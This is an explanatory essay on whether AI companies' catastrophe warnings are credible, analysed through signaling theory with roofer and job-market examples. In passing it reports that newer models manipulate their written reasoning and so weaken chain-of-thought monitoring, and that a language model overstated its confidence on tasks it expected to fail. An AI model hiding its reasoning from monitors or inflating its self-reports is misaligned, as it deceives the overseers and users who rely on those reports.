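# Are AI Companies' Catastrophe Warnings Costly Signals or Cheap Talk?

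## What AI companies have said about catastrophe, and why people doubt them

Catastrophe warnings are public statements by AI companies, their leaders or their staff that AI could cause human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. The most relevant companies here are those that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI companies. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. The chief executives of all three have signed such a warning, and all three companies keep building more capable models.

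Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, so people have had trouble interpreting AI companies' warnings of catastrophe. Some think the warnings are candid and come from the people best placed to know, while others think they are advertising. Signaling theory, which studies when to believe an interested party's statements or actions, can help analyze this dispute, but only once it is clear who gave the warnings, what they said, and who disagreed.

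### The warnings

On May 30, 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the most famous warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, as did the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta signed. There were more than 350 signatories in all. Signing committed nobody to very much, because the statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and no request that anyone stop building AI.

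Probabilities have come from individuals, usually because an interviewer asked. Insiders use "p(doom)" to mean a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

Amodei's estimates illustrate the problem. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Two years later, asked on stage for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The figure in circulation in 2026 is a 10% to 25% chance of what Axios calls a catastrophic outcome. The OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks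 and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), an AI-written summary, links that range to his appearance at a summit in New Delhi in February and makes it conditional on society failing to regulate AI properly. The range may just combine his earlier answers.

None of these is clearly an estimate of extinction. "Go wrong" includes many outcomes less severe than everyone's death, and an estimate that assumes poor regulation is not an estimate of the overall risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating the number as fixed odds. He rejects the picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

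Evan Hubinger gave a much more exact warning, naming both an event and a time frame. He leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards), so his job is to prevent the event he described. In September 2026, supporting his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put his own estimate at greater than 10% within the next decade. His post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one.

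A few days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a warning about scaling that gave no probability. Scaling means training successively more capable models with more computing power, data and research effort. OpenAI checks whether a model has picked up bad aims mainly by reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

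"Much longer" still leaves room for somewhat longer, and the essay also gives what Pachocki considers the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, which is the need to defend against other people's AI.

All this happened within about a week. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Amodei and Altman both called for slower development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

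### The leaders who disagree

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most chips used to train large AI models, is the most prominent executive on the other side. In September 2026 he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science, and he put the chance at 0% (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). Newspapers repeated the figure without the date, but Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, makes clear that he meant the chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so both men could be right, though Huang's tone does not suggest that he worries much about the years from 2030 to 2036.

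The available statements from the heads of Meta and Microsoft are older and milder. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected them in his Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. When an interviewer asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was claiming only that nothing the field would be working on in the next year came near that kind of risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals people in all areas. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had signed the extinction statement weeks earlier.

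Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took a middle position in 2025, saying he was optimistic about avoiding the doom scenarios but calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

### Sincere alarm or free publicity

Skeptics argue that a warning that your product might end the world takes only a few minutes to type and advertises the product's power. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for calculated "fear marketing" a few weeks before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, while others thought it a public-relations disaster. Huang sides with the first group, saying that executives who issue warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*).

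Skeptics also point to what the companies do. Pachocki's essay went up three days after OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* observed that OpenAI published a second post on the same day as the essay, reporting that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own work. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

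The rival account is that the speakers believe their warnings and are hurt by them. Few marketing departments would approve the statement Axios used as a comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

Some of the speakers also held these views before they had much to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People who work with the executives vouch for them. An employee of one frontier company told Lovely, after private conversations with "basically everyone relevant", that the concern was usually genuine. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*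 that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. These witnesses have an interest in their companies' reputations, which limits how much their testimony can prove.

Lovely also argues that if talking about extinction served technology companies' interests, the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft should be doing it too, but they have mostly done the reverse. This is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one against suspicion of a single company. Nvidia sells chips to everybody, while Anthropic, in Amodei's words, has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", so the same warning could easily hurt Nvidia's business and help Anthropic's.

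Altman's record shows how hard it is to choose between the two accounts from statements alone. After his stark words in 2015, he said in November 2023 that he did not think humanity would go extinct, and a blog post he wrote in September 2024 did not mention extinction. In September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". One commenter on Lovely's article thought the history up to 2024 was entirely consistent with Altman talking up the danger while doing so brought in money and dropping the subject when it no longer did. Lovely guessed that Altman believed what he said in 2015. Both the technology and Altman's commercial position changed enormously over those years, so either could have led him to change what he said.

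### Sender, receiver and type

Signaling theory describes situations like this with three terms: sender, receiver and type. Suppose a roofer inspects a house and tells the owner that the roof will not last the winter. The roofer is the sender, the party that knows something and speaks or acts. The homeowner is the receiver, who must decide what to infer. She has not inspected the roof herself, and she knows that he repairs roofs for a living. She wants to know whether he believes his own warning. That hidden fact about the sender is his type.

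The sender of a catastrophe warning is the company, or one of its leaders or staff. The receivers are customers, investors, governments, courts and the public. The type is whether the company believes its own warning, which means, roughly, whether the people who run it do. This is a simplification, since executives may disagree with one another, as Nadella and Scott seem to have done.

A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. People arguing about AI companies often confuse the two, and they usually also mix in whether the warning benefits the speaker. The roofer's warning could have any combination of these three properties.

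| Does he believe it? | Is it true? | Does saying it serve him? | The case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | He finds rot in the rafters and wins the repair job. |
| Yes | Yes | No | He finds rot in a roof he built himself and must repair it for free. |
| Yes | No | Yes | He mistakes an old stain for a live leak and sells a repair that nobody needs. |
| Yes | No | No | He makes the same mistake about his own work and repairs it for free. |
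| No | Yes | Yes | He invents the rot without climbing the ladder and wins the job. The rafters happen to be rotten. |
| No | Yes | No | He invents the rot, and the owner hires a cheaper rival, who finds that it is real. |
| No | No | Yes | He invents rot in a sound roof and pockets the fee. |
| No | No | No | He invents the rot, a surveyor exposes him, and he loses his other customers. |

An AI company does not quite fit any of these. It is like a roofer who warns that every roof in town may collapse, including those he built, but says that his are the most carefully built.

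A profitable warning is not necessarily a lie. Karpf (2026), one of Amodei's sharper critics, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Denials can be profitable too. Nvidia earns more the faster everyone builds, so Huang's 0% estimate serves him at least as well as Hubinger's 10% could serve Anthropic. This incentive is a reason to discount what Huang says, but it is not evidence that he privately thinks otherwise, let alone that AI is dangerous.

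A warning's popularity is no better a guide. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against data centers between the two posts.

Experts disagree about whether the warnings are true. The 2026 International AI Safety Report called the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous", as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Even proof that Hubinger is sincere would therefore not settle how large the risk is. Such proof would still be useful, because staff at these companies work with models that outsiders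 have not seen, and their alarm can convey some of what they know only if it is sincere.

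## Cheap talk: when costless statements can still inform

The executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement paid nothing, made no binding commitment, and gave the public nothing to check. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines them as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. "Costless" means only that sending the message costs the speaker nothing, whether it is true or false. What the listener does next may still cost the speaker a great deal.

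Speakers can have a reason to tell the truth even when talk is cheap, because listeners respond to what they hear, and a misinformed listener will make a mistake that may hurt the speaker too. People often argue that listeners should ignore cheap talk because speakers have no incentive to be truthful, which Farrell and Rabin call a verbal confusion.

Their example is Sally, who is applying for work at a firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high-ability workers and an undemanding one that suits low-ability workers, and it thinks Sally is equally likely to be either type. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then say her ability is high even if it is low, so Rayco learns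 nothing from what she says.

In the first case Sally's message is what Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling, meaning that she wants Rayco to believe it if and only if it is true. To apply the same test to Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, we can ask whether Anthropic's leaders would still want the public to believe it if they privately thought the risk was negligible. If they would, because the figure makes their product sound powerful, the estimate is like Sally's claim to the better-paid job. If they would want the public not to believe it, the estimate is credible even though it is cheap talk.

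It can always be rational to ignore all talk, even when the speaker has no reason to lie. If the listener ignores the speaker, she may as well say anything, and if she says just anything, the listener is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language. Real listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Someone who dismisses every catastrophe warning as marketing hasn't asked why the speaker would want that warning to be believed.

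Talk about intentions also reveals little if the speaker would want to be believed even when planning to do otherwise. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms saying to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both expect punishment for cheating, each may have reason to keep the bargain once the other accepts it. But the first firm would want its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat, so the offer reveals little about its plans. Dario Amodei's and Sam Altman's calls for slower development are somewhat similar, since either company would benefit if the other slowed down. Farrell and Rabin still expect such talk to help people coordinate, and they note that antitrust law treats it as dangerous for that reason.

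### How an interested speaker can be partly believed

Most speakers and listeners agree about some things and disagree about others. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and it fits the roofer and the homeowner well.

Let *t* be the true condition of the roof, from 0 (sound) to 1 (about to collapse). The roofer knows *t*, while the homeowner considers every value equally likely. She decides how much work to buy, *y*, and wants *y* to equal *t*. He wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance from what they wanted, so her payoff is −(*y* − *t*)² and his is −(*y* − *t* − *b*)². She knows *b*, and he can say anything without directly changing his payoff.

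He cannot credibly report *t* exactly. If she took his figure at face value, he would add *b* to it. If she subtracted *b* to correct for that, he would add 2*b*, and so on. But he can credibly report which of a few broad categories *t* falls in, because claiming the next category up may exaggerate by more than he wants.

Suppose the roofer says only "minor" or "serious", with the line between them at *t*₁. She buys the average amount for the category she hears, which is *t*₁/2 for "minor" and (1 + *t*₁)/2 for "serious". When a roof is exactly on the line, he must be indifferent between the two words, so the amount he wants, *t*₁ + *b*, must be halfway between the two amounts she would buy. This gives *t*₁ = 1/2 − 2*b*. The line would be in the middle if he were unbiased, but his bias moves it lower, which makes "serious" the wider and vaguer category.

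The same reasoning works for any number of categories. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Since the lengths of *N* intervals add up to 1, the first has length 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b*. That length must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* = 1/20, the condition allows at most three intervals, since three give 0.6 and four give 1.2. The three intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cut points are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The homeowner buys 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on the roofer's message. At the first cut point the roofer would like her to buy 0.18, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so he gains nothing by overstating or understating.

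By Jain and Roy's formula, these three words reduce the homeowner's average squared error to about 19% of what it would be if she ignored the roofer. The roofer benefits too. As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, he cannot raise the average amount she buys, because she already allows for his bias, so vagueness only makes her purchases fit the roofs less well.

As the bias *b* grows, the categories disappear one at a time. The third disappears when *b* reaches 1/12. The lower of the remaining two has length 1/2 − 2*b*, which falls to zero when *b* reaches 1/4, and from then on nothing the roofer says conveys any information. A roofer with that much bias, which is not outlandish, wants to replace half the roof when a quarter of it needs replacing.

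Laboratory experiments support the main prediction. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders conveyed less information as their interests moved away from the receivers'. But senders consistently conveyed more than the theory predicted, so the model may slightly underestimate how much information people convey.

### The direction of the bias

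To apply the model to a frontier AI company, let *t* be how dangerous the people running the company believe AI to be, and let *y* be how strongly the public and governments respond. A company that gains by exaggerating danger wants a stronger response than its own beliefs justify. A company that gains by hiding danger wants a weaker one, which turns the intervals around. With a bias of 1/20 in either direction, the three possible reports cover these ranges:

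| Report | Company gains by exaggerating danger | Company gains by hiding danger |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.53 |
| Medium danger | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| High danger | 0.47 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

The two companies are equally informative on average, but the listener learns less from a report of high danger when it comes from the company that likes to exaggerate. That company's belief could lie anywhere in the top 53% of the scale, whereas the same report from the company that likes to hide danger means its belief lies in the top 13%. A sensible listener would respond at 0.73 to the first company's report and 0.93 to the second's.

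Nearly every informed speaker has an interest in what listeners believe, so an AI company's interest in what people believe about its technology is therefore not enough to settle whether its warnings are informative. In judging an alarm, the direction of the company's bias matters more than its existence, at least while the bias is small enough for the company to convey anything at all. The reasoning works in reverse for reassurance, so Jensen Huang's reassurances should be vague, since Nvidia sells AI chips.

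Even an exact figure like Huang's 0% can be vague in this model, because a message means whatever set of beliefs would lead someone to send it. If a company would say "10%" whenever it privately believed anything from 2% to 40%, a listener who hears "10%" learns only that the company's belief lies in that range. Conversely, vague wording need not reflect an incentive to exaggerate. The 2023 statement gave no number, as one might expect from companies with that incentive, but a sentence that hundreds of people have to agree on will usually be vague anyway.

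The model's most troublesome assumption here is that the listener knows the speaker's bias. Skeptics and defenders of the warnings disagree about how biased the companies are, and until they settle that, they will interpret the same warning differently.

### Talking to investors and regulators at once

A company may also have different biases toward different listeners. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who knows which of two situations holds and talks to two audiences, each of which then chooses an action. It compares what the speaker can credibly say to each audience in private with what he can credibly say to both in public.

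Suppose, for illustration, that a company wants investors to think its systems are dangerously powerful and regulators to think they are harmless. The entries below show what the company gains when each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| What the company believes | Gain from honesty with investors | Gain from honesty with regulators | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is high | 3 | −1 | 2 |
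| Danger is low | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The company's statements are credible only if it gains from honesty in both rows. In private it does not, since it would exaggerate the danger to investors when danger was low and reassure regulators when danger was high. In public both totals are positive, so the company tells the truth and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants both a high bond rating and low wage demands, so claiming wealth would encourage higher wage demands and claiming poverty would hurt its rating.

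Adding a second audience can also make a company's statements less credible, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose the company would gain 1 from being honest with regulators whether danger is high or low, perhaps because it wants rules that fit the real danger. Being honest with investors gains it 2 when danger is high and loses it 3 when danger is low. Public honesty therefore loses it 2 overall when danger is low (the second row). Regulators could have trusted a private briefing, but they cannot trust a press release that says the same thing.

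An executive who gives a probability of doom on stage speaks to investors and regulators at the same time. Whether that makes the number more or less credible depends on how much the company stands to gain or lose with each audience, so pointing out that it has "mixed incentives" does not settle the question. A regulator can usefully check whether the company tells investors the same thing in private. If it says 25% to one audience and hardly mentions the subject to the other, neither audience is constraining what the company tells the other.

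Sometimes a speaker does best by being vague with everyone. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay only while they have hope of getting it, so the boss avoids saying who will. An AI company whose investors are already investing and whose regulators are already holding back is in a similar position, and could reasonably prefer a statement without a number.

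*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear experimental evidence that adding a second audience changed what senders communicated to the first.

### Reputation when no forecast comes due

All these models describe a single conversation. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI developers' explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent by themselves, because to do so they would have to be reliably correlated with ethical behavior. This condition is stricter than Crawford and Sobel's, which requires only partly shared interests, but it is a reasonable description of how people decide whom to trust, since they look at the speaker's record.

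Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled a listener who does not know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which gives even an enemy a reason to be honest for a while. Eventually, though, the enemy gains more by telling a lie that the listener will now believe. The best time to lie is when the stakes are high, so a record of honesty about small matters offers less protection on a very large one.

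Hubinger can hardly start a track record by estimating the probability of extinction. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to give Hubinger credit, and survival would be only weak evidence about the true risk. Suppose that AI has not caused extinction by 2036. This outcome had a 90% chance if the true risk was 10%, and a 100% chance if the true risk was zero. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should end up giving the 10% view a 47% chance, which is almost no change after ten years.

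A forecaster who gives probabilities can exaggerate without being caught, even when the outcomes are soon known. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyzed an AI agent that tells a user how likely it is to succeed at a task and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. They proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium for an agent whose only goal is to earn fees. If the user trusted every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by being overconfident. They also put a language model in the agent's position and told it which tasks it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 56% of those tasks.

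Their user also has to hand over a task to learn whether the agent can do it. Similarly, if governments take a warning seriously and AI development slows, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, so an honest forecaster and a fraud can both say the warning worked.

An AI company can still build a reputation on statements that can soon be checked, such as forecasts of what next year's models will be able to do. A good record on these is evidence of competence and some evidence of candor. But the enemy in Sobel's model has the same reason to build a good record, which makes it weaker evidence about the company's extinction warnings.

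### What it costs to lie

Cheap talk models assume that lying has no cost. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) drops that assumption. In its version of the Crawford and Sobel model, a speaker of type *t* who claims to be type *t*′ incurs a cost of *k* × *C*(*t*′, *t*). This cost rises at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth, and *k* scales the cost of all lies.

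Even when lying is costly, almost every speaker exaggerates, and listeners expect this and discount what they hear. A speaker who told the exact truth would be underestimated, because listeners would discount that claim too. Since the scale has a top, speakers with high types run out of room to exaggerate and bunch together on the highest claims, while listeners can infer the low types exactly. Speakers come close to telling the truth as *k* grows very large, but as it shrinks toward zero, their exaggeration becomes extreme and more of them bunch together.

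Kartik lists three sources of lying costs. One is the chance that somebody checks later and imposes a penalty, as with a tax audit, but later events can't show whether someone lied in giving a 10% chance of extinction. Another is the effort of faking evidence, as when a manager falsifies accounts, but a personal estimate involves no records to falsify. Only the third source, people's dislike of lying, still applies. Eilat and Neeman (2023) cite extensive experimental evidence of this dislike. It probably affects an employee writing under their own name more than a company issuing a press release.

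If the companies risk so little by lying about extinction and gain from alarm, then under Kartik's model we would expect their estimates to cluster near the top of the scale. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is far below that, which is weak evidence of sincerity. It is weak because an executive who announced a 90% chance of doom would have trouble explaining why he kept working on AI, so the highest estimate he could plausibly give may be far below 100%.

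People who dislike lying can also mislead without lying. Eilat and Neeman distinguish lying from deceiving, because a listener who doesn't believe a lie isn't deceived by it, and a true statement can leave a false impression. An executive could truthfully give a figure like Amodei's 25%, which was not specifically for extinction, knowing that many people will take it as the chance of extinction.

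A more precise statement, such as Hubinger's, removes that escape. Nobody can test his 10% estimate, but he also made a claim about what he and his colleagues believe, and what they have told one another could contradict it. A speaker who privately thinks the risk is one in a million has to keep that out of every email and conversation for years, which gets harder as more people know.

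## Costly signals: why the cost must be higher for an insincere company

A company can act as well as talk. Sally, the job applicant in Farrell and Rabin's example, would have claimed high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco could learn nothing by asking her. It might learn something from her degree, which took years of work. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, but the name is slightly misleading because cost alone isn't enough. Rayco can learn about Sally's ability from her degree only if the cost would have been too high for her had she been less able.

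### Degrees and peacocks

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an employer can learn about a worker's ability from their education. In its example, low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart, so it pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. Education does not make workers more productive, but *y* units of it cost a low-ability worker *y* and a high-ability worker only *y*/2, perhaps because high-ability workers find studying easier.

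Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *s* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A low-ability worker who meets this standard keeps 2 − *s*, which is worse than staying uneducated if *s* is more than 1. A high-ability worker keeps 2 − *s*/2, which is better than staying uneducated if *s* is less than 2. So any standard between 1 and 2 produces a separating outcome, in which only high-ability workers meet the standard and the employer can tell the two types apart.

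If education cost everyone the same, no standard could do this, though all workers might still get educated. Suppose half the workers are of each type and the employer assumes that anyone without education has low ability. An educated worker then earns the average of 1.5 instead of 1, so everyone will pay up to 0.5 for a qualification from which the employer learns nothing. This is a pooling outcome, in which both types act alike. An outsider who saw how much everyone had paid might easily conclude, wrongly, that the qualification indicated high ability.

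Biologists reached a similar idea. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train attracts females because it is a handicap, which shows that its owner can survive in spite of it. He later argued that signals had to be wasteful as well as costly (Penn and Számadó, 2019, *The Handicap Principle*). The idea was controversial until *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a mathematical model in which males choose how much to advertise and females judge their quality from it. Advertising is honest in this model if increasing it costs a worse male more, relative to what he gains, than a better one. Grafen notes that the signal would fail if it were free or if it cost good and bad males the same. The biologist John Maynard Smith, in an interview for Web of Stories, compared Grafen's assumption to a jeweler charging a poorer suitor more for the same ring.

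Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model, which he thought vindicated Zahavi, has a completely different logic from Zahavi's. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) concludes that signals are honest because cheating is costly, not because signaling is. A cost to an honest animal is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep it honest. Part of this dispute is about what "handicap" means, but the correction applies to companies too. People who defend a catastrophe warning by pointing out how much it cost the company are making Zahavi's argument. They also need to show that a company that didn't believe the warning would have found the cost too high.

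### When an act reveals what a company believes

Let *B* be what a company gains when others believe it is sincere, such as the trust of regulators or job applications from researchers who worry about AI. The net cost of an act is everything it costs the company minus everything it earns, leaving out *B*. The act separates the two types if

net cost to the sincere company ≤ *B* < net cost to the insincere company.

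In Spence's example, *B* is the extra wage of 1, and the two net costs are *s*/2 and *s*.

Suppose *B* is 10, and a company is considering three acts. It could publish a warning that alarms its customers and costs it 3 in profit. It could back a rule that binds only itself and costs it 12. Or it could back a rule that also binds its rivals, which costs it only 5 because customers cannot leave for an unrestricted competitor. Either rule would make a catastrophe less likely, which the sincere company values at 8. The insincere company sees no danger, so it values this at 0.

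| Act | Profit lost | Net cost if sincere | Net cost if insincere | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning that alarms customers | 3 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Back a rule that binds only itself | 12 | 4 | 12 | Only the sincere company |
| Back a rule that binds rivals too | 5 | −3 | 5 | Both |

The sincere company's net cost is almost the same for the warning as for the rule that binds only itself, but only backing the rule helps the public judge whether the company is sincere. The two companies' net costs also differ by 8 under the industry-wide rule, but both are below *B*, so even the insincere company will back it.

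An industry-wide rule would presumably prevent more harm than a rule for one company, but backing it is weaker evidence of sincerity. This is one reason support for actual laws is hard to interpret. Opposition would be more informative, because the sincere company in the example is better off by 3 with the industry-wide rule even if nobody gives it any credit. It would have no reason to oppose the rule unless it thought the rule was badly designed.

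When both companies do the same thing, neither earns the full 10, because the public cannot tell them apart. Suppose the public initially thinks a company has a 60% chance of being sincere, and assumes that any company that does nothing is insincere. Acting is then worth 6 (60% of 10), which is still more than a cost of 3 or 5.

If the public starts out thinking a company has a 40% chance of being sincere, backing the industry-wide rule is worth only 4 when every company does it. Backing it costs 5, so some insincere companies will drop out, until a company that backs the rule has a 50% chance of being sincere and backing it is worth exactly 5. At that point, every sincere company and two-thirds of the insincere ones back the rule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, meaning that a sincere company is 1.5 times as likely to back the rule as an insincere one. Real signals probably often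 work like this, shifting a sensible observer's opinion somewhat without settling the matter.

The example assumes that both types gain equally from being believed, which may be wrong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a state planning such a threat gains more from its adversaries' trust than a well-meaning state does, so it would accept any upfront cost the well-meaning state would accept. Similarly, suppose an insincere AI company would use regulators' trust to avoid inspections it would fail, which makes their trust worth 15 to it. It would then accept a cost of 12 to back the rule that binds only itself, so backing the rule would no longer show that a company is sincere.

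Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, show that an act can distinguish a sincere party from an insincere one even if it costs both the same, as long as the sincere party gains more from it, for instance because it expects to stay in the relationship longer.

Even when a signal costs insincere senders more, a sincere sender may have no suitable signal available. Spence gives the case of workers who can get only one unit of education or three. Low-ability workers would also find one unit worth getting, and nobody would find three worthwhile. AI companies may have a similar problem if their main choices are to sign a statement or to shut down. Spence also describes an employer who demands so much education that nobody gets it, so the employer never meets a worker who could prove the demand unreasonable. A skeptic who would accept only a shutdown as proof of sincerity could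 be in the same position.

### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a national leader to make a threat or promise believable. The leader can sink costs by spending money immediately, for example on mobilizing troops, or tie hands by taking a public position, so that voters will punish any retreat from it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

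A roofer who warns that a roof won't last the winter could support his warning by spending a day examining the attic without pay, but a dishonest roofer who hoped for a large job would do the same. He could instead promise the homeowner $5,000 if an independent surveyor finds the roof sound. This costs him nothing if he is honest and right, but a roofer who invented the damage should expect to lose $5,000. A roofer who is honestly mistaken would make the same promise, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than of the roof's condition.

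Tying hands tends to be more costly for an insincere company than for a sincere one, which is often not true of sinking costs. But tying hands works only if someone notices when the company breaks its word and can impose a large enough penalty.

Suppose that, instead of backing a law, the company promises to follow the rule that binds only itself, and pays a penalty if it breaks the promise after the public has come to trust it. The earlier numbers show how large that penalty must be.

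- If the penalty is below 4, even the sincere company breaks its promise. It already has the public's trust, and following the rule would cost it a net 4.
- If the penalty is 5, the sincere company keeps its promise. The insincere company makes the same promise, enjoys the public's trust for a while, then breaks its word and still comes out ahead. The promise itself tells the public nothing, although what the company does later will.
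- If the penalty is above 10, the insincere company does not make the promise, because both keeping it and breaking it would cost more than the trust is worth.

A broken promise is therefore poor evidence that a company never believed in the danger, because the company may have believed in it and still found the promise too costly to keep.

Patell and Guest add that a penalty that looks large today may look small later. If powerful AI produces enormous economic growth, sums that would now ruin a country or company could become trivial to whoever controls the AI. Intentions can also change, because governments replace their leaders and leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest are writing about states, but companies also replace their chief executives, and even a perfect signal of the current one's intentions is little evidence of what the next one will intend.

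### Four ways to pay

Quek (2020) observed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that sinking costs and tying hands differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes the amount. These can vary separately, so there are four possible mechanisms rather than two. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

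| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Investing in large facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of how data centers use AI chips |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

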